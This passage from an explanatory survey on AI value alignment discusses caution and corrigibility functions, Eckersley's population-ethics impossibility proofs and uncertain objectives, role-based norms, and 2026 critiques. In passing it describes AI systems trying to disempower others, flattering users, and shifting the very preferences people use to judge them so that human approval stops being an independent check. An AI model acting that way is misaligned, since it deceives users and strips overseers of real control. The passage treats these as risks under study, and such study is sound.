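Armstrong argues that such a simplified part is also enough for this purpose. People with very different moral and political views agree that a cleaning robot shouldn't smash vases. Defining caution or corrigibility is easier than defining a complete utility function for humanity, because one definition is compatible with many sets of values.

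The first half of the argument applies directly to Nayebi's caution function. The proofs hold for any list of measures the designer chooses, so they can't show that the list protects what people care about. For example, none of the five functions explicitly includes keeping people alive, so a designer would have to add that. The second half supports Nayebi's approach because it gives a reason to expect wide agreement on a short list.

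Other researchers reply that Armstrong's counterexamples consider every possible utility function, while a real system would probably learn concepts closer to human ones. On this view, informal reasoning can justify reasonable confidence in a system, though it cannot establish that the chance of failure is as low as one in a billion. Another reply is to measure how much an action changes the system's ability to pursue various goals. A nuclear war would reduce its ability to achieve almost anything, even goals chosen without regard to human values. This measure weakens the nuclear example, but the designer must still choose the goals and decide how large a change is acceptable.

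### The case for uncertain objectives

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) objects to using any single utility function for decisions with high stakes for people's lives. He draws on proofs, including one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

1. Start with a population in which everyone has a welfare of 100. Raise everyone to 101 and add a very large number of people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living. This doesn't make things worse.
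2. Now give everyone a welfare of 2. If enough people were added, this is at least as good, because it removes a huge inequality.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better.
4. But a population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, so the original population is at least as good as the last one.

Each step rests on a common moral intuition, but together the steps form a cycle. A utility function ranks all outcomes without cycles, so it must violate at least one of the intuitions. Adding more utility functions to the candidate family doesn't help, as with other cyclic preferences.

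Eckersley therefore proposes objectives that are explicitly uncertain. One option is to allow the answer that two outcomes can't be compared. At least two comparisons in a cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it.

The other option is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one intuition in the cycle, so the intuitions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n steps, at least one intuition therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. For the four steps above, that is 25% or more.

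A Bayesian system with several candidate utility functions already has this kind of uncertainty, but loses it when it averages the candidates into a single function. Eckersley suggests that the system instead take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the second most likely one by a clear margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

In the earlier three-plan example, suppose u1 and u2 each have a probability of 40% and u3 has 20%. Plans A and B are then equally likely to be best, so a system following Eckersley's rule asks for help. A Bayesian system picks plan C, which has the highest average score. Eckersley's rule depends only on how likely each plan is to be best, not on how much the person could lose. Asking is sensible if someone can answer, but if no help is available, C is the better compromise, although it is the least likely to be best.

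Some philosophers respond to the impossibility proofs by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build one of these conclusions into a system while there is no consensus on which to accept. Nayebi's proposal partly avoids the problem, because a system that waits for approval leaves the hardest choices to people. But Eckersley notes that people also overlook important principles, and can make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable but together lead to a bad outcome.

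Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain objectives will not do so unless others threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley does not prove either conjecture in the paper.

### Norms for particular roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether AI should be aligned with preferences. They argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from their reasons and values, that preferences change with time and context, and that people may have no rate at which they would trade some of their values against others. A reward function can't represent someone who finds two options incomparable, because it always ranks one above the other or scores them equally.

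Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned reward functions only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Allocating donor hearts is arguably such a task. For a general assistant, they recommend following the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate. Following these standards could differ from satisfying users' preferences. For example, *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that users may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to real understanding.

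Like Nayebi's position, this one allows different short lists for different settings. Nayebi's formula can favor separate lists. If 1,000 people have to agree on one list of ten objectives, M × N² is 10 million. If there are 100 roles, each with ten norms and 20 people to negotiate them, the total is only 400,000, although there are 100 times as many norms. This comparison uses only the lower bound and assumes that a small group can legitimately decide for each role.

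Norms can conflict. An assistant that should be both honest and kind needs some way to choose when it can't be both, and a consistent rule for choosing may amount to a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that rational agents don't have to be consistent across all situations, so a system could have coherent preferences within its role without a utility function for every situation.

Recent critics question how much agreement on a short list can achieve. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone, and that values can change later. It argues that perfect alignment is impossible, so the realistic goal is to make failures rare and minor. *Positive Alignment* objects that lists of safety rules assume a consensus about what is harmful, and that a system can obey every rule and still serve people badly over time. Nayebi's list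 is open to this last objection because it leaves everything beyond safety to the task function, which has the smallest weight.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that AI systems that are each aligned can still cause harm together. For instance, thousands of corrigible trading systems could each wait for their user's approval and still crash a market through their combined sales. Each user could switch off only one system, so nobody could switch off all of them. The paper adds that AI systems may change the preferences by which people judge them, in which case the approval that Nayebi's system waits for would no longer be an independent check.
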